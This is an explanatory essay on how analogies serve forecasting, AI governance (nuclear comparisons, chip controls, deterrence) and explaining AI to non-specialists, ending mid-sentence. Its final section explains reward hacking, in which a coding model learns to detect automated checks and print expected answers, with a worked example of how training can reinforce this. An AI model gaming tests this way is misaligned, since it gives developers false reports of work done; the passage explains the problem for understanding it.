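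Kokotajlo wants people to stop saying "outside view" and name the method they are using. A reviewer of the post objected that people also misuse words like "truth" and "capitalism", and that it would be enough to ask what someone means. Kokotajlo called this sensible but stood by his own proposal. Another commenter agreed that the term had made Hanson's reasoning sound stronger than it was, but still found it useful for arguments that rely on patterns rather than mechanisms. I think the reviewer is right that people don't need to drop the term, but Kokotajlo is right that they should name their method, because a listener learns very little from "On the outside view, this is unlikely" without the list of cases.

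### When a base rate is worth having

Weather forecasters show how well people can judge their own uncertainty when they have a good reference class. Kahneman and Tversky describe studies in which people gave a range that they were 98% sure contained some quantity, such as the population of a country. The true value should have fallen outside the range 2% of the time, but it typically fell outside more than 25% of the time. Weather forecasters' ranges for the next day's temperature were about as reliable as they claimed. They see similar conditions repeatedly and find out the next day whether they were right.

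A base rate is most informative when there are many independent cases with recorded outcomes and the cause behind them still operates. Few questions about new technology meet these conditions. It is also easy to overestimate how independent the cases are. For example, the electrification of factories in America, Britain and Japan does not provide three fully independent cases, because the countries that started later could learn from those that went first.

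A single case may have too short a record. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery in Eastport, Maine, it relied on the example of Milford Haven, a British oil port. Green and Armstrong recount that two researchers objected in 1986 that Milford Haven hadn't operated long enough to show it was safe. Ten years later, a supertanker ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

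The method is useless when a forecaster picks one to three cases after reaching a conclusion. With three equally weighted cases, the forecaster can produce a forecast of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% by choosing which cases to include. One protection is to have one person choose the cases and another score their similarity without knowing the outcomes. This is difficult with famous cases, such as the replacement of horses by engines, because the scorer already knows the outcome.

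Forecasters can also ask smaller questions that have more precedents. A company can find dozens of earlier software projects and check how many finished late, whereas nobody has dozens of precedents for what AI will do to the world economy.

### Checking forecasts against growth data

Hanson's preferred model fits two million years of history, but it overestimated growth in the two decades after he fitted it. In the model, the industrial part of the economy catches up with the older part in 2020, when overall growth is halfway between the farming and industrial rates, or about 5.5% a year. The world economy has recently grown by roughly 3% a year, which would double it in about 23 years.

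This is evidence against the 6.3-year figure, but only weak evidence about whether a faster mode is coming. In Hanson's illustration of a switch, the growth rate rises by less than 0.4% of its previous level in one year and by 6% in the next. Starting from 3%, the rate would rise to 3.01% and then to about 3.2%, which economists would probably dismiss as noise. Within six years of the first noticeable change, the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. Anyone waiting for the growth figures to confirm such a forecast would get very little warning.

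Forecasts for the next few years mostly draw on analogies with electrification and computers, and they disagree about whether AI will spread slowly or soon bring a surge in productivity. Growth in American output per hour since late 2019 has only matched the average since 1947, so a forecaster could have predicted it without considering AI, by using all the years since 1947 as the reference class. The data so far can't show whether AI is causing a surge or growth is returning to normal.

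The choice of curve matters too, especially over long periods. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds strong evidence across countries and periods that total factor productivity grows by similar amounts each year, rather than by a constant percentage. Suppose productivity starts at 100. Adding 2 a year gives 120 after ten years, and growth of 2% a year gives 122. After fifty years the results are 200 and 269. The difference hardly matters when forecasting the effect of AI to 2036, but for a forecast to 2076 it could matter more than the choice of past technology.

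## The comparison with nuclear technology in AI policy

People who write about AI often compare it to nuclear technology, because there are few cases from which to learn whether governments could jointly control a dangerous technology. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified to the US Senate in May 2023, he named the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, as a precedent for regulating AI. Others have proposed an AI version of the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs.

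Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to give advice about AI. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for works in English, using terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation", and found more in their reference lists. To qualify, a work had to focus on AI's risks or governance, engage properly with a nuclear case or theory, and make recommendations. The works fall into four problem areas:

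| Problem area | Nuclear history used | Example of a lesson for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early development | The discovery of fission in 1938 and the first attempts at international control | Radical proposals can win serious support for a short time |
| International security | Deterrence and Cold War rivalry | Threats of retaliation might protect AI infrastructure from attack |
| International institutions | The IAEA and arms control treaties | Check the hardware, because software is hard to inspect |
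| Domestic safety | Regulation of nuclear power | Make developers show that risks are below a set limit |

Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology has three uses that don't require close similarity. The comparison supplies concepts for thinking about rivalry between states, helps identify policies that are likely to fail, and makes bolder policies easier to discuss. Hatz is replying to critics, who often say that the two technologies are too different for the comparison to be useful.

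The way Hatz chose the works biases the review toward this conclusion. Someone who studied the IAEA and found no lessons for AI regulators might well have made no recommendations, and so wouldn't be among the 43. The review is good evidence of how researchers use the comparison, but it can't show how often they try it and find it unhelpful.

### Chips as uranium

A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and getting one of them is the hardest step in making a bomb. Rosenthal and Stern explain this in a 2019 book chapter excerpted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*. Without either material, a government can't build the weapon, however good its physicists are. Advanced AI similarly needs large numbers of specialized chips, which only a few companies can make. By analogy, governments could limit who builds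 the most powerful AI by controlling the chips.

Nuclear weapons have spread less than President John F. Kennedy feared, but only partly because of controls on materials. In 1960 he worried that as many as 20 countries might be able to build them by 1964. As of 2023 only nine had them, and just three of those had acquired them after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970. Many countries that could build a bomb have chosen not to. Japan and most NATO members rely on American protection, and other governments fear sanctions. Controls on materials also didn't stop North Korea, one of the world's poorest countries, from testing a weapon in 2006. Limits on the supply of uranium and plutonium worked alongside policies that made countries less interested in having a bomb, and an AI policy that only restricts chips would have no equivalent of those policies.

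The comparison also fails in some ways on the AI side, and Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues (2024), who make a detailed case for controlling chips, accept two of them. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation. Also, anyone who obtains a trained model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can copy the model and needs chips only to run it. Running it takes far fewer chips than training it did, although running it for millions of users would take many.

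The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends mostly on physics, while better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed to reach a given level of AI ability. A legal limit expressed as a number of chips would therefore need regular updating.

This still leaves a way to find and slow the largest training projects before there is a model to steal. Rosenthal and Stern note that export controls need every major supplier to apply the same rules, because buyers will otherwise go to the most lenient one. This practical lesson also carries over to AI, since it depends on how buyers behave rather than on the properties of uranium. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal (2024) is also meant to give countries a reason to cooperate. It combines domestic regulation and a promise to share AI's benefits with limits on exports to countries that don't join.

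### An IAEA for AI

Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957 and gave it a larger role through the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. Countries that already had the weapons promised to pursue disarmament. Inspectors look for early signs that a country is diverting nuclear material to weapons, and the agency's board can report violators to the UN Security Council. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) counts this arrangement, along with the ban on chemical weapons, among the strongest precedents for binding rules on AI.

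*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists three common objections:

- **Agreement.** Governments agreed about the nuclear danger in 1957 but don't agree about the most advanced AI. The paper replies that international summits and scientific reports will help to build agreement.
- **Software.** Inspectors can weigh uranium, but AI is intangible.
- **Failure.** Some critics say the IAEA itself has failed. The paper answers that most assessments credit it with building consensus on inspections and detecting violations.

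The objection about software is the most serious. An inspector can count the chips in a data center, but the same chips can be used to train a dangerous model or to answer customers' questions. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military versions are often identical and inspectors could not tell them apart without looking into military and commercial secrets. Instead of a universal treaty, they propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognizable, for example by using distinct hardware. Baker (2023), one of the works in Hatz's review, is more hopeful and argues that checking compliance could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons if governments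 concentrate on chips and develop the methods early.

The objection about agreement relies on a doubtful version of nuclear history. Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, calls it too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima and Nagasaki convinced world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They took more than a decade to create the IAEA, and several people involved in early nuclear policy thought the spread couldn't be stopped. President Dwight Eisenhower, who proposed the agency in 1953, also wanted to make nuclear technology respectable and to shape the new world order.

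Röhrlich, who has written a history of the IAEA, also disputes the idea that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses while AI has none. Most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were arguments about where that line was, and governments adopted the rules they could agree on, which weren't always the most foolproof. Misunderstanding nuclear technology can therefore make AI seem more different from it than it is, as well as more similar.

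People are still adapting nuclear oversight to AI. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access to AI models may make the world less safe, and proposes international oversight modeled on the IAEA and the NPT. Serious or repeated violations would go to an international enforcement body. Member states could then respond with export controls or cut the violator off from shared computing power.

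The threat of expulsion is weaker for AI than for nuclear technology. A country that loses its supply of reactor fuel eventually has to shut its reactors down, while a country expelled from the AI scheme could keep using every model it had already downloaded, though it would have more trouble training the next one. The penalty would therefore work best against countries that depend on the shared computers and poorly against those with plenty of their own.

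### Deterrence by sabotage

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each had enough well-protected missiles to destroy the other even after a surprise attack, so neither could gain by striking first. Strategists called this mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the idea in 2025 as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. According to Hatz, the proposal relies on each power's AI infrastructure being vulnerable to attack. A state that tried to dominate the others by building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would risk having its rivals disable the project, and that risk might deter it from trying.

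In this analogy, the attempt to build superintelligence corresponds to a nuclear first strike, and sabotage corresponds to retaliation. But nuclear retaliation follows an obvious attack, while sabotage has to happen before the AI project succeeds, when rivals can only guess how close it is. They might act on a false alarm or wait too long. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, even if they are wrong. He adds that cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations can be secret, and a state that doesn't know who attacked it can't credibly threaten to retaliate.

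Another difference is that putting data centers underground would make MAIM less stable, because rivals could no longer disable them, whereas putting missiles in submarines made the Cold War more stable, because each side knew the other could always hit back. In this respect data centers are more like cities, which the superpowers deliberately left exposed when they limited missile defenses by treaty in 1972. Under a similar treaty for AI, companies would have to leave their most expensive computers open to attack by foreign governments while protecting them from everyone else.

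In their study of early nuclear policy, Zaidi and Dafoe point out that additional nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country can reliably retaliate, but there is no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being an advantage. A state that has enough missiles could therefore still want better AI.

James Fearon, another contributor to the collection, doubts that even very advanced AI would let a state destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces or block its missiles. If he is right, a nuclear power has less to fear from coming second in AI, and less reason to risk a war by attacking a rival's data centers. Mueller's point about belief still applies, since a frightened leader might attack anyway.

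The comparison doesn't justify predicting that rivals will hold back, but its vocabulary is useful. Mueller uses deterrence theory to sort the ways of preventing an attack on an AI project into three categories: making the attack fail, threatening to punish the attacker, and rewarding restraint. Applying these categories to a particular data center raises the question of whether its owners could identify an attacker.

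### What the Baruch Plan teaches

The boldest proposals for controlling AI draw on the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which an American committee produced in 1946. The report proposed a United Nations authority that would own and operate every mine, refinery and plant involved in making nuclear material. The authority would also run its own reactors, supply fuel to national power stations and inspect them. Many people took the idea seriously because they expected the next major war to destroy whole cities, and because most of the scientists who had worked on the bomb supported the proposal.

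Bernard Baruch, the American representative, presented a revised version to the UN. It added punishments that no country could veto and would have let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union rejected it and had tested its own bomb by 1949.

Researchers draw several lessons from this failure. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) think the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make America's lead permanent, and that they warn AI proposals with the same effect will look just as unfair. They contrast the plan with the NPT, which became possible once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop anyone else from getting the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude from how far the plan got that radical schemes can win broad support, even from skeptics, but that secrecy, confused policymaking and worries about security can quickly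 undermine that support. Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) suggest a form of international control they call "NPT+", which would let advanced AI spread to a limited extent, with rules for its use and shared benefits.

These lessons can conflict. An early proposal is likely to fail if agreement has to wait until the major powers are equally vulnerable, but waiting is a mistake if political support fades within a few years. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that a single case is weak evidence, and this one depends on whether the Soviet Union would have accepted a fairer plan, which nobody can know. The Soviet Union was already working on a bomb with the help of spies in the American program, so it may have preferred to catch up whatever the terms.

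Boudreaux and colleagues have the stronger argument because they compare the failure with a later success. But the NPT also required much less. It let the superpowers keep their weapons, so its success is weak evidence about whether countries would hand their most valuable AI to an international authority.

### Why few scholars call it an arms race

Journalists and politicians often describe the competition between the United States and China as an AI arms race. Hatz finds that scholars tend to reject the term for AI development as a whole, because AI has uses across the economy and isn't a specific weapon.

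In a pure arms race, each side builds weapons because the other does, and both could be just as safe with fewer, so mutual limits can leave everyone better off. But a country that agrees to stop developing most kinds of AI gives up something valuable. For example, if a Chinese company develops a program that finds tumors earlier, American patients can benefit from it too. It therefore takes further argument to show that both sides would gain by stopping. That conclusion is more plausible for military AI, where scholars accept that an arms race could happen.

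Some researchers have looked for a better comparison. Stafford and colleagues (2022) combine the nuclear arms race with patent races, in which competitors don't know how far they have to go and the first to finish gets most of the reward. In their model, closely matched rivals are especially dangerous. Safety work can also backfire, because developers who feel safer may release their systems sooner. Barnhart (2022) uses the space race to argue that governments may compete for prestige as well as power.

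Avoiding the phrase "AI arms race", which Vaynman and Volpe use in the title of their chapter, doesn't settle whether the competition is dangerous. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage argues that rivalry already leads AI companies to cut corners on safety, and that the consequences will grow with the technology. Sarah Kreps thinks the greater danger is a long period in which governments can't tell how advanced their rivals are, so a faster and more open race might be safer. The editors point out that the answer depends partly on whether competitive pressure makes rivals less open.

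### Szilard's secret

A popular story about nuclear secrecy says that Hitler never had an atomic bomb because the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded colleagues to hide one crucial measurement, which German scientists got wrong. If the story is true, an AI company could cripple a rival's program by withholding the right result.

In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Weart describes how physicists in the United States withheld a measurement that mattered for building nuclear reactors. To keep a chain reaction going in natural uranium, a reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. In 1940 Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson found at Columbia University that carbon absorbs very few, so graphite, a form of carbon, might work. Leo Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but kept it secret after George Pegram, a senior colleague,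 asked him to. The Germans later concluded from their own experiments that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They relied on heavy water instead and never had enough of it. Weart suggested that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

The story leaves out what the German army knew. The historian Mark Walker, who studied the original German records for a 1989 book, found that the physicist Wilhelm Hanle had traced the misleading result to impurities in the graphite and told the army how to make it purer. The army chose heavy water mainly for economic reasons. Walker has since explained that the army also decided nuclear research couldn't affect the outcome of the war, and transferred the project to a civilian agency.

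*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) checks the wartime measurements against modern data. The German graphite contained about seven parts per million of boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. That was more boron than in any graphite Fermi's team considered. In a February 1942 review, the German army mentioned the impurities but said that making purer carbon was practically impossible. Park and colleagues agree, whereas Walker implies that pure enough graphite was possible but not worth the cost. On either account, the army knew its graphite sample was impure when it made its choice.

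The secret figure was also less reliable than it seems in the story. Fermi's result for carbon's absorption was 3.0 millibarns, and the modern value is about 3.15. But Park and colleagues think he almost certainly got this close by mistake, and when the Americans repeated the measurement in 1942, they got 4.9. They built a working reactor that December because they had found an exceptionally pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania for making graphite. Germany had no such coke and was short of every other kind because it needed coke for steel.

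The lesson about secrecy fails Bartha's first requirement, that the link hold in the source of the analogy. The corrected history fits the comparison between chips and uranium better, because Germany lacked a material, but it supports that comparison only weakly. German graphite makers had used American petroleum coke until imports stopped in January 1940. The Americans didn't find out how much its purity mattered until well after that, so nobody can have cut off the supply to prevent a German reactor.

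Szilard may still have been right to ask for secrecy. *New report* (2015), a summary by the AI safety institute MIRI of a study by Katja Grace, concludes that his efforts probably slowed the German project on average across the ways things could have gone. It adds that they may have made little difference in practice, because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

In 1939 Leo Szilard tried to get physicists in America, Britain, France and Denmark to stop publishing their work on fission. By Weart's account, the Americans and British were ready to cooperate, but a French team led by Frédéric Joliot refused. The French doubted that everyone would comply and worried about losing credit and funding. They had also probably seen a press release that wrongly said an American group had already published the same discovery. Their next paper prompted scientists in Germany and Britain to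 alert their governments. AI companies that agreed to withhold dangerous results would have similar doubts about one another.

Soviet spies got information out of the Manhattan Project despite its tight security. Hatz reports that Toby Ord (2022) therefore warns AI developers not to put off safety research until the last moment in the hope that secrecy will keep them ahead.

### What would count against the comparison?

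Hatz argues that discovering that a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI is a valuable lesson. It can be, but if both similarities and differences count as successes, no result could show that the comparison is useless. Whaling treaties also contain many policies that wouldn't suit AI, but nobody would consider that a reason to study them.

A difference between nuclear technology and AI is informative when someone had a good reason to expect the nuclear policy to work for AI. The IAEA meets this condition because influential people were already proposing a copy of it. It also matters whether people needed the comparison to reach the conclusion. Anyone who knows that software is easy to copy can see that it will be hard to control, without knowing any nuclear history. It is harder to infer from facts about software that a rival will reject a plan that locks in your lead, so the comparison with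 the Baruch Plan may have been useful for that warning.

The claim that nuclear history makes bold policies easier to discuss needs a stricter test, because a historical precedent can make a bad idea respectable as easily as a good one. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report shows that serious people can propose international ownership of a dangerous technology and get a hearing, but nobody ever tried the arrangement, so the report isn't evidence that it would work.

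Lempert and colleagues suggest a controlled test for their history workshops. A test of this kind could partly settle whether the nuclear comparison helps, by giving some groups nuclear history, others the history of another technology and the rest no history. If judges who didn't know which group was which rated the nuclear groups' proposals no higher than the others, the comparison would be adding little. It would be doing harm if the nuclear groups more often overlooked private companies or everyday uses of AI.

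Critics have reason to expect some harm of that kind. Governments controlled and paid for nuclear technology in its first decades, while private companies lead in AI and sell it for thousands of purposes. Control by a small group of advanced countries could also widen the gap between them and everyone else, a complaint people already make about the nuclear rules. Hatz concedes that AI changes so quickly that a different part of nuclear history may become the most relevant before researchers finish studying the current one. Hatz also argues that scholars should keep examining the comparison because policymakers already use it. That is a good reason for the research, but it would apply equally if the comparison were misleading.

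Of the comparisons between AI and nuclear technology, the one with power station regulation is the least dramatic and may be the easiest to defend. A company that runs a nuclear power station has to show the regulator that certain risks are below a set limit, and some researchers want AI developers to do the same. This comparison doesn't depend on treaties or rival superpowers, and in both cases a company profits from a system that could harm people who live nowhere near it. Its weakness is that engineers can't yet calculate the chance that an AI model will behave dangerously the way they can calculate the chance that a pump will fail. Reporting accidents and near misses, which has helped to make nuclear power safer, is easier to copy. Ortega (2025) recommends that AI developers decide in advance which events they will have to report.

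## Explaining how AI works to non-specialists

Legislators need some idea of how AI works to decide how to regulate it, and few of them are engineers. An analogy can quickly give them a basic understanding, but it can also leave them with a false belief, as one did with Amy, the pupil who thought that electric current slows down at a resistor.

Science teachers have a procedure for preventing this. CSUN's *Science Teaching Series*, a university guide, recommends the Teaching-With-Analogies model of Glynn and colleagues, which is based on what expert teachers and authors do. It has six steps, which might have gone like this in Amy's class:

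1. **Introduce the target.** A battery drives current round a loop of wire.
2. **Review the source.** A pump drives water round a loop of pipe. The class works out that the water speeds up in a narrow section.
3. **Identify the relevant features of both.** The liters passing each second matter, but the color of the pipe doesn't.
4. **Map the similarities.** The rate of flow corresponds to the current, and the narrow section to the resistor.
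5. **Say where the analogy fails.** A cut pipe leaks, but a cut wire doesn't.
6. **Draw conclusions.** A narrow section reduces the flow all the way round the loop, so a resistor reduces the current everywhere.

Someone explaining AI to a busy audience should choose one relation to teach before looking for an analogy, because each extra relation could lead to a false conclusion. It helps to finish with a question that the analogy doesn't answer. For example, a pupil who has learned that a battery is like a water pump could be asked what happens to the current as the battery goes flat. Pumps don't run down that way, so a pupil who can answer has understood how push and flow are related. Donnelly and McDaniel, in *Use of Analogy in Learning Scientific Concepts*, tested details and inferences separately. Explainers should do the same, since people can remember a comparison without being able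 to reason from it.

The source of an analogy should be something the audience knows well, or something simple enough to teach on the spot. In *Teaching by Analogy*, Gray and Holyoak (2021) point out that the students who used the story of the general to solve the tumor problem had not known the story beforehand.

Following a procedure doesn't guarantee a good analogy. *Improving University Life Science Instruction with Analogies* examined teaching plans by 75 graduate teaching assistants who had learned a similar step-by-step method. Most used it systematically, but some of their analogies gave students too much to keep in mind or treated things as people without correcting that impression. Treating the subject as a person is an especially easy mistake to make when explaining AI.

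### When one comparison isn't enough

An analogy that helps at first can hinder learning later. *Multiple Analogies for Complex Concepts* (Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues, 1988) describes medical students who had learned about blood flow by comparing blood vessels to household pipes. In a rigid pipe with steady pressure, the main opposition to flow is resistance, which depends mostly on the pipe's width. Blood vessels also stretch, and the heart has to speed up a mass of blood with every beat, both of which affect how hard it is to move the blood.

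The students knew that blood vessels are flexible, and most had studied a full account of all three factors. But they still tried to explain everything as resistance. They thought stretchiness mattered only because it changes a vessel's width, and some confused the density of blood with its thickness.

Heart failure makes the heart get bigger, and its cause lies in how the muscle is activated. Other students compared the enlarged heart to an overstretched balloon and concluded that stretching had made it fail. Related mistakes appeared among some doctors and in some popular textbooks.

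Spiro and colleagues found that warnings didn't help much. Even when teachers and textbooks stressed the limits of an analogy, students tended to remember the analogy and forget the limits. The remedy they propose is to add further analogies, choosing each one to correct something the previous ones got wrong. Their example is a muscle fiber, which contracts when tiny arms inside it pull on a neighboring strand:

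| Comparison | What it gets right | What it gets wrong or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Rowing crew | Many small arms pull like oars | The arms don't pull in time, and oars slip through water instead of gripping something |
| Turnbuckle (a threaded sleeve that draws two rods together) | Something attached moves toward the middle, up to a limit | There are no small arms, and no guide to how far the fiber can lengthen |
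| Woven finger trap | The covering limits how far the fiber can stretch | It doesn't show what produces the force |

The students keep the rowing crew for the anatomy and use the finger trap when they think about stretching. This seems sensible, but Spiro and colleagues had not finished formal tests of their method for combining the pictures. Their evidence about the mistakes came from open-ended discussions that were mostly meant to study other things. There was also no comparison group, so some students might have misunderstood the heart just as badly without the balloon analogy.

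### Testing analogies for an AI's decisions

A group at Delft University of Technology has tested whether analogies help people use AI advice. In *It Is Like Finding a Polar Bear in the Savannah!*, He, Balayn and colleagues (2022) paid 100 online workers to write 600 analogies for the reasons behind an AI's decisions. One compared diagnosing prostate cancer from a pattern of glands to recognizing a unicorn by its horn. Experts rated an analogy as more helpful when it was simple and when the relations in it more closely matched those in what it explained. But we can't tell from experts' ratings whether an analogy helps a layperson make decisions.

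The group therefore ran an experiment, which He, Balayn and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the Analogical Portal to Explainability*, describe. They asked 280 people, nearly all with little medical knowledge, to judge whether 14 photographs of skin showed something benign or malignant. After each judgment, participants saw the AI's answer and could change their own. The AI was right about 10 of the 14 photographs, or 71%. Five groups saw different explanations:

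| Shown with the AI's answer | Correct overall | Correct after first disagreeing with the AI | Switched when the AI was right and they were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 63% | 50% | 53% |
| A feature and the strength of the evidence | 64% | 49% | 49% |
| A plain sentence on what the feature indicates | 65% | 65% | 70% |
| The sentence and an analogy | 62% | 51% | 54% |
| The sentence, with an analogy on request | 63% | 55% | 58% |

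The analogies didn't improve understanding. Afterward, the four groups that had received explanations were about equally good at picking out the features that indicate cancer. The plain sentence increased acceptance of correct advice the most, and adding an analogy removed nearly all of that gain. The sentence may also have made people too willing to accept wrong advice, and no explanation significantly changed overall accuracy. On average, participants in every group did worse than the AI alone.

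The analogies themselves may explain the result. In one example, participants read that a certain kind of streak is definitely a sign of malignancy, followed by the analogy that a beak is definitely a sign of a bird. The analogy only repeated how strong the evidence was, without explaining what the streaks are or why they matter. One participant complained that it was "essentially saying water is wet". Only about a quarter of those who always saw the analogies found them helpful, compared with about half of those who could ask for one. The experiment is good evidence against adding an analogy to a sentence that is already clear, but much weaker evidence about analogies that explain how something works.

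In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) gave 281 people an AI's predictions about loans and used analogies to explain how accurate the system was. The analogies had no significant effect on how people used the AI's advice. A second experiment, in which 248 people each saw analogies from several fields, had the same result. Successful analogies slightly increased people's stated trust in the AI but did not improve how well they relied on it. The researchers suspect that participants overestimated their own skill at the task, which explaining the AI's accuracy would not correct.

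Analogies can also unintentionally lower people's ratings of small risks. He and colleagues recount an earlier study in which people rated risks of 1 in 100 and 1 in 900 on a seven-point scale. Adding an analogy lowered both ratings by a full point but didn't help people tell the two risks apart.

### Six comparisons for language models

Most people now meet AI as a language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text and produces text of its own. Mishra and Henriksen (2026), in *The Mirror and the Black Box*, collected dozens of metaphors for such programs, from "calculator for words" to "oracle", and noted what each one highlights and hides. Six common comparisons each contain something true:

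| A language model is like... | Correct lesson | False conclusion it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | It writes by predicting the next piece of text, over and over | It can't produce anything new |
| A "stochastic parrot" | Fluent writing isn't proof of understanding | Its answers are only empty repetition |
| A "blurry JPEG of the web" | It keeps patterns from most of what it has read, not full copies, so it can get details wrong | Everything it writes is a worse copy of something online |
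| A brain | It has many simple connected units, and training changes the connections | It learns and feels as people do |
| An actor playing a role | The same model can present very different characters | What it does is only pretend |
| Something grown and not built | Nobody writes its behavior line by line | Nobody can control it or answer for it |

**Autocomplete** is accurate about how the text comes out. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next piece of text, picks one, adds it to the end and starts again. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

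P(text) = P(first piece) × P(second | first) × P(third | first two) × ...

The formula doesn't limit how much computation goes into each probability. A phone can suggest "you" after "thank" by counting common phrases, but predicting the next line of a correct proof may require working out the mathematics. The formula also doesn't limit the model to text that somebody has already written.

In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a many-dimensional shape. Sophie Huiberts, a researcher in the field, described the conjecture that month in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* as one of the two big open problems in optimization, and the mathematician Gil Kalai reported the result in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*. Lean, a program that checks every step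 of a proof, verified the disproof. The model couldn't have copied the answer from its training text, because nobody had found it yet. It is therefore wrong to conclude from the "autocomplete" analogy that AI can't produce anything new, though the analogy still supports the weaker conclusion that a probable sentence may be untrue.

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues. "Stochastic" means that chance plays a part in the output. Pease, Ackerman and Murray-Rust explain in *God, Servant, Master or Friend* that the 2021 paper criticized language models for producing fluent language without true understanding. The phrase later became an insult, implying that the output is meaningless and any apparent reasoning is an illusion.

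Mishra and Henriksen still think that language models are sophisticated parrots "for all practical purposes", which is hard to defend after the Hirsch disproof, because a correct proof is useful in practice whatever its author understood. Their warning about fluency is better. Listeners treat fluency as a sign of knowledge because a person who talks fluently about a difficult subject has usually had to study it, but a language model is fluent about everything, including subjects it gets wrong.

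Pease and colleagues defend the models by arguing that human brains also work by prediction. But two systems can both predict and have little else in common, so this is weak evidence that a model understands anything. The mathematical results are stronger evidence of what models can do, though they don't show whether a model understands its work.

In 2023, the writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a "blurry JPEG of the web". A JPEG saves space by discarding some of a photograph's detail, and the computer fills in something plausible when it displays the picture. The comparison is a good way to explain why a chatbot might credit a real researcher with a paper that doesn't exist. But models can now look things up, so it fits a model answering from memory better than one consulting documents. Making Science Public's *Observing shifts in metaphors for AI* (2025) notes that some people already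 consider the complaint about invented references out of date. The analogy again fails for the Hirsch disproof, because there was no original of it on the web.

One unusual problem with comparing AI to a **brain** is that people feel they understand brains because they have minds. Mishra and Henriksen point out that knowing what thinking feels like is different from knowing how it works. The students who thought they understood water made a similar mistake. People also learn from very few examples, while a language model needs far more text than anyone could read.

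The choice of comparison could affect copyright. Making Science Public quotes Michiel Smit's observation that if AI is a brain, training is learning, which copyright doesn't forbid. If AI is only a tool, like a camera, copyright should protect what people make with it. An AI company might want to use both arguments, but neither follows from how the models work.

Thinking of a model as an actor helps people understand why it can be a cheerful tutor in one conversation and a villain in the next. It also gives them a reason not to take its statements about its own feelings at face value. The comparison was less misleading when models only wrote text. An actor playing a burglar only pretends to steal, but an AI agent playing an office assistant sends real emails and deletes real files. The comparison also implies that a model has a private self apart from its roles, as an actor does, which nobody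 has shown.

The phrase "grown, not built" explains why engineers can't open the program and find the line responsible for a bad answer. But developers choose the training data, decide what to reward, test the result and decide whether to release it. That gives them far more control than a farmer has over the weather, so legislators shouldn't accept "it grew that way" as an excuse. Comparisons with evolution and with aliens raise similar questions, mostly in arguments about whether AI is dangerous.

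As with the muscle fiber, these comparisons can correct one another. Autocomplete shows how a model produces text, and the blurry JPEG shows why details may be wrong. Neither covers how developers train a model further by rewarding good answers after it has learned to predict text.

### A pupil who learns to pass the test

In this later training, a model attempts a task many times, and a person or a program gives each attempt a score, called the *reward*. Training then makes whatever scored well more likely, even if the score is a poor measure of what the developers wanted. An analogy for this training should teach this relation between the score and what the model learns.

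Suppose a model is learning to write software, and each program faces 100 automatic checks. An honest attempt passes 70 of them on average. The model can also write a program that recognizes the checks and prints the expected answers without doing any of the work, which passes all 100. If one attempt in a hundred uses this trick, the average score is:

0.99 × 70 + 0.01 × 100 = 70.3

In an example with invented numbers, the trick scores 29.7 points above the average and an honest attempt scores 0.3 below it. A common form of training makes above-average methods more likely and below-average ones less likely, so the trick can become more common without anyone intending it.

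Most adults know a pupil who passed exams without learning much, which makes school a good source:

| School | AI training |
|---|---|
| Pupil | Model |
| Knowing the subject | Doing the task the developers wanted |
| Exam | Automatic checks |
| Marks | Reward |
| Memorizing the answers to questions that come up every year | Exploiting a flaw in the checks |
| A job that requires the subject | Use by customers |

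The experiment with skin photographs suggests starting with a plain statement and adding the comparison only where it helps. A version for a legislator might go like this:

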